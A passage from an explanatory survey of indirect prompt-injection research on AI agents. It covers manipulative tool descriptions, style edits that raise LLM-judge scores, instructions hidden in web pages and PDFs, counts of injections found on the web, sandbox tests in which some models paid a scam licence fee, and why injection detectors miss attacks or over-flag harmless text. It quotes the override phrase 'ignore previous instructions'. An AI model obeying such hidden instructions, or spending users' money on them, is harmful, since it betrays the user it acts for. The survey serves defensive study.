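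Results varied widely between models and between servers. Across all four styles, Gemini chose the promoted server 92% of the time and GPT-4o 22%, not much more than the 17% expected by chance. GPT-4o always chose the exaggerated version of the web search server but never chose six of the other seven exaggerated versions. Each of these server results comes from ten requests with the same description, so it is closer to one trial than to ten. Wang and colleagues also assumed the 17% baseline instead of measuring it, which is risky because the order of the options strongly affected the models that Faghih and colleagues tested.

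Similar attacks can lead an agent to a harmful tool rather than an overpriced one. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) used a language model to generate names, descriptions and parameter lists for malicious tools, without injecting any instructions. The attacks succeeded 81% to 95% of the time across ten scenarios and four agents. They leaked private data while mostly leaving the user's task intact. In *MCPXKIT*'s tests (2025), descriptions that presented a tool as the best option succeeded more than 70% of the time. When descriptions called the original tool deprecated and pointed the model to a malicious one, the malicious tool replaced the original more than 80% of the time.

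Most of the models named in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. The results show that the weakness was widespread then, but current models may respond differently. They already respond differently to forged reasoning.

### Style edits that raise a model's verdict

Choosing between tools or products is a kind of judgement, and researchers have studied more directly how style affects judgement in LLM judges, which score the results of many attack studies. Developers also use these judges to rank chatbots and select training data.

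In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) tested how far an attacker can raise a judge's score through style alone. Their program, BITE, starts with a good answer and can make eight kinds of edit, such as lengthening the text or changing its tone. In each round it picks an edit, has a language model apply it, and sends the new version to the judge. The change in score shows how well the edit worked.

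BITE has to balance repeating edits that have worked against trying others that might work better. This is known as a bandit problem, after the gambler who must choose among slot machines. For an answer represented by a list of numbers *x*, BITE picks the edit *b* with the highest value of

*x*ᵀθ_b + α √(*x*ᵀ A_b⁻¹ *x*)

The first term is the expected gain in score, based on earlier rounds. The second is a bonus for edits the program has rarely tried on similar answers, and α sets the size of the bonus.

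After 25 rounds, the average score had risen by 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the judge. More than 65% of attacks raised the score. Openly telling the judge to give a high score, or using other standard injections, raised the score by at most 1.3 points with any judge. The style edits also worked on factual questions, where presentation should matter least.

Most of the gain came from trying many edits rather than from how BITE chose them, so an attacker who can try enough edits may not need a special method. When Yang and colleagues applied BITE to automated reviews of scientific papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average score of 5.28 before the attack, 7.18 after edits chosen at random and 7.44 after edits chosen by BITE. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern.

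The edits may also have improved some answers. Another language model judged that most edited answers were more than 90% similar in meaning to the originals, but a longer version could still be more complete. However, quality can't easily explain some of the disagreements between judges. For example, Gemini and Qwen gave higher scores to text with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek gave lower ones. All the judges favoured longer answers and more italics. Edits tuned for one judge often failed on another, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which model the victim uses.

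An agent comparing two hotel pages makes a similar judgement, but Yang and colleagues did not test agents that act on their choice. Their results suggest that a seller could lead an agent to rate a product higher without changing any fact about it.

### Formatting without an attacker

Formatting can affect a model even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the same invented facts as bulleted text with headings, plain lines, prose or tables, then asked questions about them. With up to about 64,000 tokens of text, every model recalled at least 98% of the facts in every format.

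Differences between formats appeared as the models neared the limit of what they could handle. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain lines and 82% to 87% from the other formats. At about 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did best with plain lines (87%) and worst with prose and bulleted text (67% each). Each figure comes from only 20 questions, asked three times. Many of Sonnet's errors with bulleted text were refusals to answer, so the format affected how often it answered as well as how much it recalled.

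No format was consistently best for recall, so a seller can't rely on a table or a list to get a fact noticed. On a short page, like the one for the 9:40, the agent would probably take in the facts in any format. But it also has to weigh those facts. Eliav cites 2025 work by Liu and colleagues in which models gave the most weight to evidence in tables and the least to unstructured text, largely regardless of its content. If that holds for agents, an agent could give a claim more weight in a table than in a paragraph.

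Human preferences are one possible source of such biases. Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, so a model could learn the same preferences. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Bold text had the strongest association with winning of the formatting features they measured. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, and 11% higher odds after also controlling for length and language. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%.

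This association doesn't prove that bold text leads people to vote for an answer, because nobody showed the voters the same answer with and without it, and bold text may often come with clearer organisation. Zilinskas and colleagues also found that adjusting the rankings for presentation did not make them match outside tests of ability any better, though one might expect it to if formatting were pure bias.

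The link between such votes and a model's own preferences is even more speculative. The voters and the judges in the BITE experiments both tended to favour longer answers, which is consistent with a common source, but the judges' opposite reactions to special characters fit that explanation less well. Yang and colleagues propose another route, in which models pick up stylistic preferences by training on text from other models. To test whether the preferences come from human votes, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same votes, removing the formatting from the answers for one copy, and compare what the copies choose.

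### The enthusiasm conjecture

Ye and colleagues conjecture that the mood of an enthusiastic shopping page could carry over to the agent. They reason that every input token slightly changes the model's internal state, and that role confusion leaves the page's voice only partly separate from the model's own. They compare this to advertisements that use colour and movement to excite people into buying.

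They offer the conjecture as a research idea and say almost no work exists on it. Their early tests gave mixed results, for which they published no figures. Text about cockroaches on food product pages did not make agents buy less, although it would put off most people. Trust and scepticism seemed easier to influence.

The experiments on tool descriptions give the conjecture little support. Making the tone professional or casual had almost no effect, and Wang's emotional descriptions did much worse than those that hinted at expert approval. Models seem to respond more to what a description claims than to its tone. But these descriptions were short, and a long shopping page could have a stronger effect.

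Even if enthusiastic pages sold more to agents, the model might be treating enthusiasm as a sign of quality, as a person might with an excited review, rather than picking up the page's mood. To test this, researchers could have the agent read an enthusiastic page about an unrelated product before it shops. The agent should become readier to buy other products if the mood carries over, but not if it treats enthusiasm only as evidence about the product described.

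### Where honest marketing ends

Some wording that raises a tool's usage is harmless or even good practice. The designers of MCP recommend adding usage examples to tool descriptions, and Faghih and colleagues found that such examples increase a tool's usage. The examples did not make GPT-4.1 or Qwen more accurate overall in that test, so an honest developer who followed the advice would have taken usage from an equally good competitor without helping the user.

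A list of suspicious words also can't separate manipulation from honest description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes adding words such as "recommended", "most secure" and "fastest" among its examples of preference manipulation. But some tool is the fastest, and its developer has good reason to say so. Similarly, a claim of 100,000 users is ordinary advertising if it is true and dishonest if it is false, whether the reader is a person or a model, and the description alone doesn't show which it is.

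Legitimate systems and attacks can use the same method to write descriptions. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) describes a legitimate system that uses a language model to rewrite an agent's skill descriptions based on feedback about how requests were routed. A single rewrite captured most of the available improvement. ToolTweak also rewrites descriptions using feedback, but it rewards a description for every request it attracts. The legitimate system aims to send each request to the right skill, so a description that attracted unsuitable requests would count as a failure.

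This difference in aim is the most useful distinction, but outsiders can rarely tell what a seller was aiming for. A seller who tests thousands of versions of a page and keeps the most profitable may not know why it works, or whether it works on people or agents. It is more practical to measure the effect by comparing the agent's choice with the one it makes from a neutral page with the same true facts. If the agent books the 9:15 after reading the neutral page but the 9:40 after reading the praise, the wording has cost the user €24 for an equally long journey. Limits on what the agent may do would not prevent this, because the user authorised it to book either train.

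The test is harder to apply when the options are equally good. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, the user lost nothing whichever copy the model chose, and in a real market the main victim would be the competing developer. Wang and colleagues estimate that one promoted server could divert about $248,000 a year from five popular web search servers. That estimate depends on guesses, such as that 1% of installations pay for the service and make ten calls a day, so it only illustrates how a seller could profit. If the wording claims nothing false and the user pays no more, calling it an attack on the user is an exaggeration, though competitors may still have reason to complain.

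## Text that models read and people do not see

Anyone can see the praise for the 9:40 on the page. An operator that writes for agents may prefer to hide such text from human customers, who might find it odd or report it. Web pages, emails and PDF files allow this because the software that displays a file to a person can handle it differently from the software that prepares it for a model.

### Rendered pages and extracted text

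A web page arrives as HTML, which contains words, markup and styling rules that set the colour, size and position of the words. A browser applies these rules when it draws the page, but an agent's page-reading tool often uses a text extractor that keeps only the words. The extractor therefore returns hidden words as ordinary text, including white words on a white background, words shrunk to a single pixel, and words placed off the screen or set not to display. Walsh (2026) notes in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that websites once used white-on-white text to improve their search rankings, and that it has now appeared in a US court filing.

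Other hidden text is in parts of the file that a browser doesn't display, such as comments developers leave in the code, alt text that describes images for people who can't see them, and metadata that describes the page to search engines. A web server also sends headers, which are technical lines that come before the page. The table shows what typically reaches a model, though tools vary.

| Location of the text | Text extractor | Full page code | Screenshot |
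|---|---|---|---|
| White, tiny, off-screen or undisplayed words | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Comments | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Alt text and metadata | Often not | Yes | Usually not |
| Server headers | No | Only if the tool adds them | No |

An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person sees, but it may be able to read text too faint for people to notice. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the browser company Brave on injections that use such text.

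Attackers can also hide changes within a word. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that had such characters between the letters of its injected text. The words look normal to a person and a model may still recognise them, but a filter that searches for the exact words no longer finds them.

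### Worked example: a page about bin collections

In *Hidden prompts in web content* (2026), Adrian Saxton describes publishing a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. He hid five of them, one each in a code comment, an image's alt text, a block that the page didn't display, white text and a one-pixel element. The sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The instructions included running a command, emailing his configuration files to an outside address and telling him that the £52 collection service was free.

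The text extractor dropped the comment and the alt text. The other four instructions, three of them hidden, reached the model as ordinary page text alongside the collection days. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, including through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

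These were three runs on one person's system, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks work. They do show that hidden text can get past the extractor and still fail to influence the model.

### Worked example: a quiz with an invisible problem

A PDF can contain a text layer that software reads separately from the printed page. The layer makes a document searchable and lets screen readers speak it aloud, but it doesn't have to match the page. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (November 2026), James Howard describes two algebra quizzes that looked identical when printed, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of one quiz also contained a sixth problem, a request that AI solvers identify themselves, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a phrase from *The Shining*.

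Howard gave each quiz to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Neither assistant visibly followed the hidden instructions about identity, the signature or the phrase. But both solved the sixth problem and noted that it wasn't on the visible page. Claude said it had included the problem for completeness.

The user wanted a complete answer sheet, and the sixth algebra problem looked like part of that job and overrode no instructions. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that models follow requests more readily when the requests fit the user's task. However, each assistant was run only once on each quiz, and solving an extra equation harmed nobody. The same method could do more damage if it put a false price or an extra payee in the text layer of an invoice.

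### What hiding changes

Hiding text keeps people from noticing it but doesn't itself make a model comply. If an extractor discards the styling, a hidden instruction and a visible one produce the same input, so hiding the instruction has no effect on the model. It does let the attacker write things that would look absurd in public. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on a single page that advertised a scam product. They were meant to get an automated ad checker to approve the page.

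When a model receives the full page code, hiding an injection may work against the attacker, because the code shows that the text is not meant to be displayed. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real websites, gave the pages to 13 models in four forms and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on extracted text, 1.1% on the full HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the raw server response, which includes the headers.

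Some pages were too long for some models, and 20% of the HTML runs failed. Leaving those runs out only raises the HTML rate to about 1.4%, so the failures don't explain the gap. Khodayari and colleagues think the markup helps models recognise hidden text. But HTML is also much longer than extracted text, and an instruction may have less influence when surrounded by code. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. Extraction may also have removed some of the 100 injections, in which case 3.9% would understate the rate for instructions that reach a model.

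The models only had to summarise pages and had no tools, so none of these rates measures harmful tool calls. The pipeline also matters a great deal. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email took over a summariser that had no safeguards.

### What researchers have found on the web

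Khodayari and colleagues also made the most detailed count. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, added results from two other search services, and reviewed the matches. About half were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. The other 15,387 were injections, and most were hidden from human readers.

| Location | Injections | Share |
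|---|---|---|
| Server headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
| Metadata | 221 | 1% |
| Page text, hidden by styling | 2,703 | 18% |
| Page text, visible | 236 | 2% |
| Page text, removed or unreachable when checked | 1,669 | 11% |

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display and text extractors usually ignore, so many would never reach an agent that reads extracted text. Injections were also rare, appearing on 9,676 pages in the main crawl, or about eight in every million.

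More than half of the hidden instructions were meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them produce random numbers. Thousands were meant to protect a site's content or expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets or system prompts.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching crawled pages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, messages to deter AI crawlers and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction, mostly crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so this figure is hard to interpret. The increase could easily be chance if it was from 50 cases to 66, but not if it was from 5,000 to 6,600.

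In the same week, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases from live websites. Four were in comments, four were in text hidden by styling, one was in metadata, and one was visible. One page had a comment with full instructions for an agent to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, while another site had hidden text with a request for a poem about corn. Sewani didn't test whether any of the ten worked on a model.

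He suggests that wording shared between sites points to organised tools. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Copying could also explain the shared wording, since a site owner can easily reuse a well-known phrase.

Google sells AI models and ends its post by describing its work to protect them, while Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and promote them in their reports. These commercial interests give the companies a reason to choose alarming examples and to describe experiments as attacks, though they don't make the examples false.

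### Zscaler's two campaigns

Unlike the other company reports, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* includes tests of agents on the sites the company found. Zscaler sells security products, and the report advertises the company's ability to detect these sites.

In one campaign, attackers disguised a page as documentation for a Python library. They put a claim in its structured data that a programmer needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, then repeated the claim in off-screen text with an instruction for the agent to buy the key. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that had a web browser and a payment tool, with no spending limit and no real money. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

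This doesn't show that the hidden text caused the payments. The page also showed the payment options to human visitors, and Zscaler reports no test without the hidden parts. The trick may have worked mainly because it presented the payment as a routine step in the user's task. Many real spending limits would allow a $3 purchase, so the absence of a limit matters less than it might seem. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the price may be deliberately low for that reason.

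The other campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text contained instructions to ignore earlier directions and rank the fake site first. Zscaler asked the same number of models which sites were trustworthy. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when given other sources but not the real site's address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given nothing else. No model accepted it when the real site was available for comparison. A reliable source to check against also affected whether models accepted the false dashboards in ClawSafety.

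Zscaler's results come from a sandbox, although it describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency wallet in the licence scam had received payments, but SC Media reports that none were for the small amount the site requested, so there is no confirmed case of an agent paying.

### Overt commands and what phrase searches miss

Nearly all the hidden text in the largest study consisted of overt commands. Khodayari and colleagues classed 99% of their injections as attempts to replace the model's task, and 54 templates covered 95% of the collection. The styling only hid these commands from people and did not make them more persuasive.

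But that 99% is partly a result of the search method. The researchers looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find mostly commands of that kind. Google's search began with similar phrases, and Sewani's used only four phrases. These searches would probably miss a hidden notice that the 9:15 has sold out, or an extra algebra problem. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound and say the number of injections with other wording is unknown.

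Some attacks use subtler wording that could appear on a page without a stock phrase. The licence scam presents a payment as ordinary troubleshooting. The hidden text in the scam advertisement claims that a compliance team has already approved the ad, although it also includes direct orders. Unit 42 found a fake betting site with a visible footer that called it the official site and the only one to trust.

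To find out how common subtle injections are, researchers could take a random sample of pages with hidden text, whatever its wording, and have people read that text. This would still miss visible attacks, but it wouldn't depend on assumptions about how attacks are worded.

### Comparing the two versions of a page

Software can use the same idea to protect an agent by rendering a page, working out which words a person could see, and comparing them with the words the model is about to receive. Khodayari and colleagues similarly checked whether injections they had already found were visible. They loaded each page in a browser, waited 30 seconds, located the text, and checked its size, colour and position, and whether anything covered it.

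This kind of comparison would catch the white text on Saxton's page and, if it worked on PDFs, Howard's sixth problem. It would also catch a hidden false statement, because it detects mismatches rather than suspicious words. Detecting invisible characters also requires comparing the exact characters, since the words look the same in both versions.

The check can't help with visible text, such as the betting site's footer and the praise for the 9:40. A website may also send one page to an agent and another to the checking software, or add text after a delay. The check therefore works best on the copy of the page the agent reads, when the agent reads it.

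False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Legitimate pages contain a lot of text that isn't on the screen, such as labels for screen readers, image descriptions, collapsed menus, and answers hidden until a visitor selects a question. One of the injections Sewani found used a styling class that comes with common web design toolkits and has legitimate accessibility uses. Zero-width characters also have legitimate uses, for instance in Persian text and some emoji.

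The number of hidden cases also depends on how "visible" is defined. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Many people can read text slightly below that level, so some of their 2,703 hidden cases may have been visible. A lower threshold would produce fewer false alarms but let an attacker use faint text with contrast just above it.

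None of these studies measured how often the comparison would flag an honest page. Khodayari and colleagues checked only text that had already matched a suspicious phrase, so their results can't provide that rate. Deleting all hidden text would avoid having to judge it, but the agent could lose the menu it needs to reach the timetable or the description of an image that contains the fares.

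## Why filters miss these attacks

Comparing a page's visible words with its extracted text can reveal hidden words, but it doesn't show what the words are for. For that, most products that protect agents use a detector, which scans incoming text for injections and flags what it finds. A filter is a detector that also blocks the text it flags.

### How detectors work

The simplest detector searches for phrases from known attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web this way, and about half of their matches were harmless. A more flexible method compares new text with past attacks and flags anything similar. Every widely used tool that *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) examined relied on phrase lists, similarity searches, trained classifiers or some combination.

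A trained classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned (trained further) on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run agents. *RAISED* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the classifier scores each new tool output, and if the score suggests an injection, the software replaces the whole output with a note that data has been omitted. If the output is a timetable page, the agent loses the timetable as well as the suspicious line.

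A larger, general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two such models the user's request and one tool output, then asked them whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. A judge costs more to run than a small classifier, but it can take the user's task into account.

Classifiers and judges usually produce a score, and whoever deploys them chooses the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. The true-positive rate is the share of hostile texts flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

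### Hostile text that matches honest text

An attacker might plant a false report that two records don't match, like the declarative alert in ClawSafety. A legitimate monitoring tool could produce the same sentence after finding a real mismatch, so a detector that reads only the sentence can't tell the two reports apart.

The total variation distance measures how far apart two kinds of text are. If *H* is the distribution of hostile texts and *B* the distribution of benign ones, the distance is

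TV(*H*, *B*) = max over *E* of |*H*(*E*) − *B*(*E*)|

Here *E* can be any set of texts, and *H*(*E*) is the chance that a hostile text is in *E*. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

The texts that a detector flags also form a set. The chance that a hostile text is in it is the true-positive rate, and the chance that a benign text is in it is the false-positive rate. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed the largest difference for any set:

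true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*H*, *B*)

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses this bound to explain the limits of software for detecting AI-written essays, but the same mathematics applies to any two kinds of text. A better model or more training data can bring a detector closer to the bound but never past it.

If each wording is equally common in false and true discrepancy reports, the distance between the two distributions of wording is zero. No detector can then do better than a coin toss, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes for the same situation in AI-text detection. A detector that caught 95% of the false reports would also flag 95% of the true ones.

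Attacks as a whole are easier to detect than those that read like benign text, because an order to ignore earlier instructions looks very different from most benign text. But if a share *s* of hostile texts is indistinguishable from benign text, the distance between the hostile and benign distributions is at most 1 − *s*. With *s* at 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught every other attack would still have a true-positive rate of about 70%. Attackers can also raise *s* by writing more statements if filters block their commands.

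Filters can sometimes detect these attacks by examining more text from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that even a small difference between two distributions becomes detectable with enough independent samples. A filter might therefore catch a site that publishes hundreds of slightly odd pages, but a single false notice wouldn't provide enough samples. If the two distributions are identical, more samples don't help.

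A detector can get around the bound only by using information beyond the text, such as the user's task, the sender's identity or a second record. Extra information can make a real detector worse, even though it can't hurt the best possible one. Liu gave the user's request to Sheltron, a small classifier for agent inputs. Its false-positive rate on harmless tool outputs from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it for that.

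The two judges made better use of the request. At a threshold that produced 1% false alarms, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in two agent benchmarks. But a judge can't determine from a request for a train ticket whether the 9:15 has really sold out. OpenAI argues that detecting a fully developed attack is the same problem as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. It says that filters between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such attacks. It publishes no detection rates to support this, but for false statements the argument follows from the bound.

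### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Even when hostile text looks different from honest text, its rarity causes trouble. If π is the share of incoming texts that are hostile, the share of flags that are real is

π × true-positive rate / (π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Suppose one text in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million texts, it would flag 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 106 would be correct, so a person reviewing the flags would soon learn to dismiss them.

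The share of hostile texts is unknown and depends on what an agent reads. In the main web crawl by Khodayari and colleagues, about eight pages in a million contained an injection. At that rate, about one in 1,300 of the same detector's flags would be correct. The crawl's count is a lower bound, and agents don't read random pages, so the real share of correct flags could be much higher or lower.

A second check can help a lot. One with the same error rates as the first would leave about 90 real flags and 100 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. That assumption is optimistic, because detectors often make the same mistakes.

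False alarms also add up over a task. An agent that reads 20 harmless tool outputs, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 18% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. If each false alarm stops the task, the agent fails that often even when there is no attacker.

Liu measured how often fifteen detectors raise false alarms. He replayed the tool calls that correctly solve the tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attacks, so every flag was a false alarm. He then added published attacks and measured how many each detector caught with its threshold set to give 1% false alarms. BIPIA, an older benchmark, plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

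| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
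| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The first two columns use each detector's default threshold. At that setting, PIGuard flagged a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence. A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose didn't predict its rate on tool outputs. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of the outputs from τ-bench.

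Newer detectors did much better, and the best of them caused almost no false alarms. But Liu had only 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, false alarms outnumber real flags by more than 100 to 1 in the example above. Judging a detector for heavy use would take tens of thousands of harmless outputs from the agent it is meant to protect.

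Detectors also raise false alarms on web pages. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), strong general-purpose models used as detectors rejected many harmless pages. A small detector fine-tuned for the task did better, but still wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages, depending on the input format.

### Memorised patterns and perceived sources

PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2% of those in AgentDojo at the same false-alarm rate. Liu traced the gap to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were in that data, but they came from the same generator as the BIPIA training inputs and appeared in the same kinds of documents.

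PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in product names inside τ-bench's tool outputs. In this new context, PIGuard was no better at detecting the attacks it had been trained on. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist an injection, such as a command in a web page to upload a file of secrets. The model could identify the page as tool output and therefore ignore any command in it, however the attacker phrases it. Or it could have memorised that requests for secret files are a common attack, but this defence fails when a new attack doesn't resemble the examples it memorised.

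Ye and colleagues make this distinction about the models that run agents, but it applies even more strongly to filters. A classifier that receives only the text has no direct information about where it came from, so it can only learn patterns in the text. Sheltron is a partial exception because it also accepts a source label. Its false-alarm rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled the outputs as tool results instead of using a generic label. The change didn't consistently improve detection, though. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Sheltron detected slightly more attacks with the tool-result label on τ-bench but fewer on AgentDojo.

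In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested what detectors respond to by separately varying whether an instruction sounded harmful and whether it stood alone or was inside a document. A detector that recognised injections by their structure would react to an instruction that appeared where it didn't belong. The three detectors tested (ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2) reacted mainly to harmful wording. All three missed injections that changed the model's behaviour without sounding dangerous, such as an instruction to answer in another language.

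The detectors were also highly confident when they missed attacks. Biswas set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on one set of prompts, then kept it fixed for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, but in every case they gave the missed attacks an average probability of at least 99% of being harmless. Having a person review only borderline scores would therefore catch few of these attacks.

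An instruction to answer in another language is harmless in itself, and a developer might reasonably want a filter to let it through. But Biswas also ran the missed attacks on two small Qwen models and found that the detectors had let through most of the attacks that worked. A general-purpose language model used as the judge missed the same kind of attack, which is one reason to doubt that a second check would make independent mistakes.

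Detectors that read a model's activations can learn irrelevant patterns too. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a program given only text lengths and positions in the conversation scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test for such detectors. This was possible because the attacks in the test data tended to appear at different points, or in texts of different lengths, from the harmless examples.

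Training the detectors on matched pairs, such as the same conversation with and without the injection, reduced false alarms on conversations without an injection from between 41% and 80% to between 4% and 27% across six open models. The detectors still caught most attacks that had fooled the agent. Matched pairs therefore help, at least in applications like those used for training, but they can't teach a detector to distinguish a true notice from a false one with the same words.

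### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A detector that relies on suspicious words will also block harmless text that contains them. *InjecGuard* (2024) named this problem over-defence and found that two leading detectors classed a harmless sentence as malicious because it contained the word "ignore". For the same reason, a detector could block a security bulletin that an agent had to summarise.

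*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that single words have this effect. The researchers inserted a word common in attacks into harmless prompts, and an unrelated technical term of similar length into copies of those prompts. The attack word raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while the unrelated term did not. The position of a question also mattered. On one set of questions, a version of Llama 3 trained with StruQ, which teaches the model itself to resist injections, refused the first of two harmless questions in a prompt 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without that training, the model refused the second only 4% of the time.

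*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows that a detector can score well on ordinary tests and still flag many harmless prompts. One detector scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, but it also flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three detectors they trained, and none reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the test, but not on prompts from public collections.

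These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the one-third figure doesn't estimate how often the detector would fail in normal use. Some newer models also handle suspicious words well. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite model flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other models flagged none. A detector can flag no harmless prompts and still miss attacks, so these results are hard to interpret without each model's detection rate.

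Ye and colleagues point out another drawback of models that resist attacks by memorising dangerous patterns. A model that checks uploads for such patterns has to treat every upload as suspect, including one that its user requested. Its decision then depends less on who gave the instruction and more on its criteria for what people should be allowed to do.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can change the text until it gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve defences against attacks that adapt in this way. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

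Nasr and colleagues searched for successful attacks in four ways. One used gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect a model's output. Another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success, and a third repeatedly varied the most promising texts. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

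Four of the defences were filters of this kind. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags text more readily, since it also blocked many harmless outputs in Liu's test. Human competitors produced 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

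Many of the successful texts were style attacks, including one that resembled a routine note about company policy. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can't flag such texts, especially out of context, without flagging many more harmless ones. The search found this overlap between hostile and honest text without using total variation distance.

Detectors that check the agent's behaviour instead of the wording also failed. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summary task. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the tool output, not the user's request, probably prompted them. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with that information.

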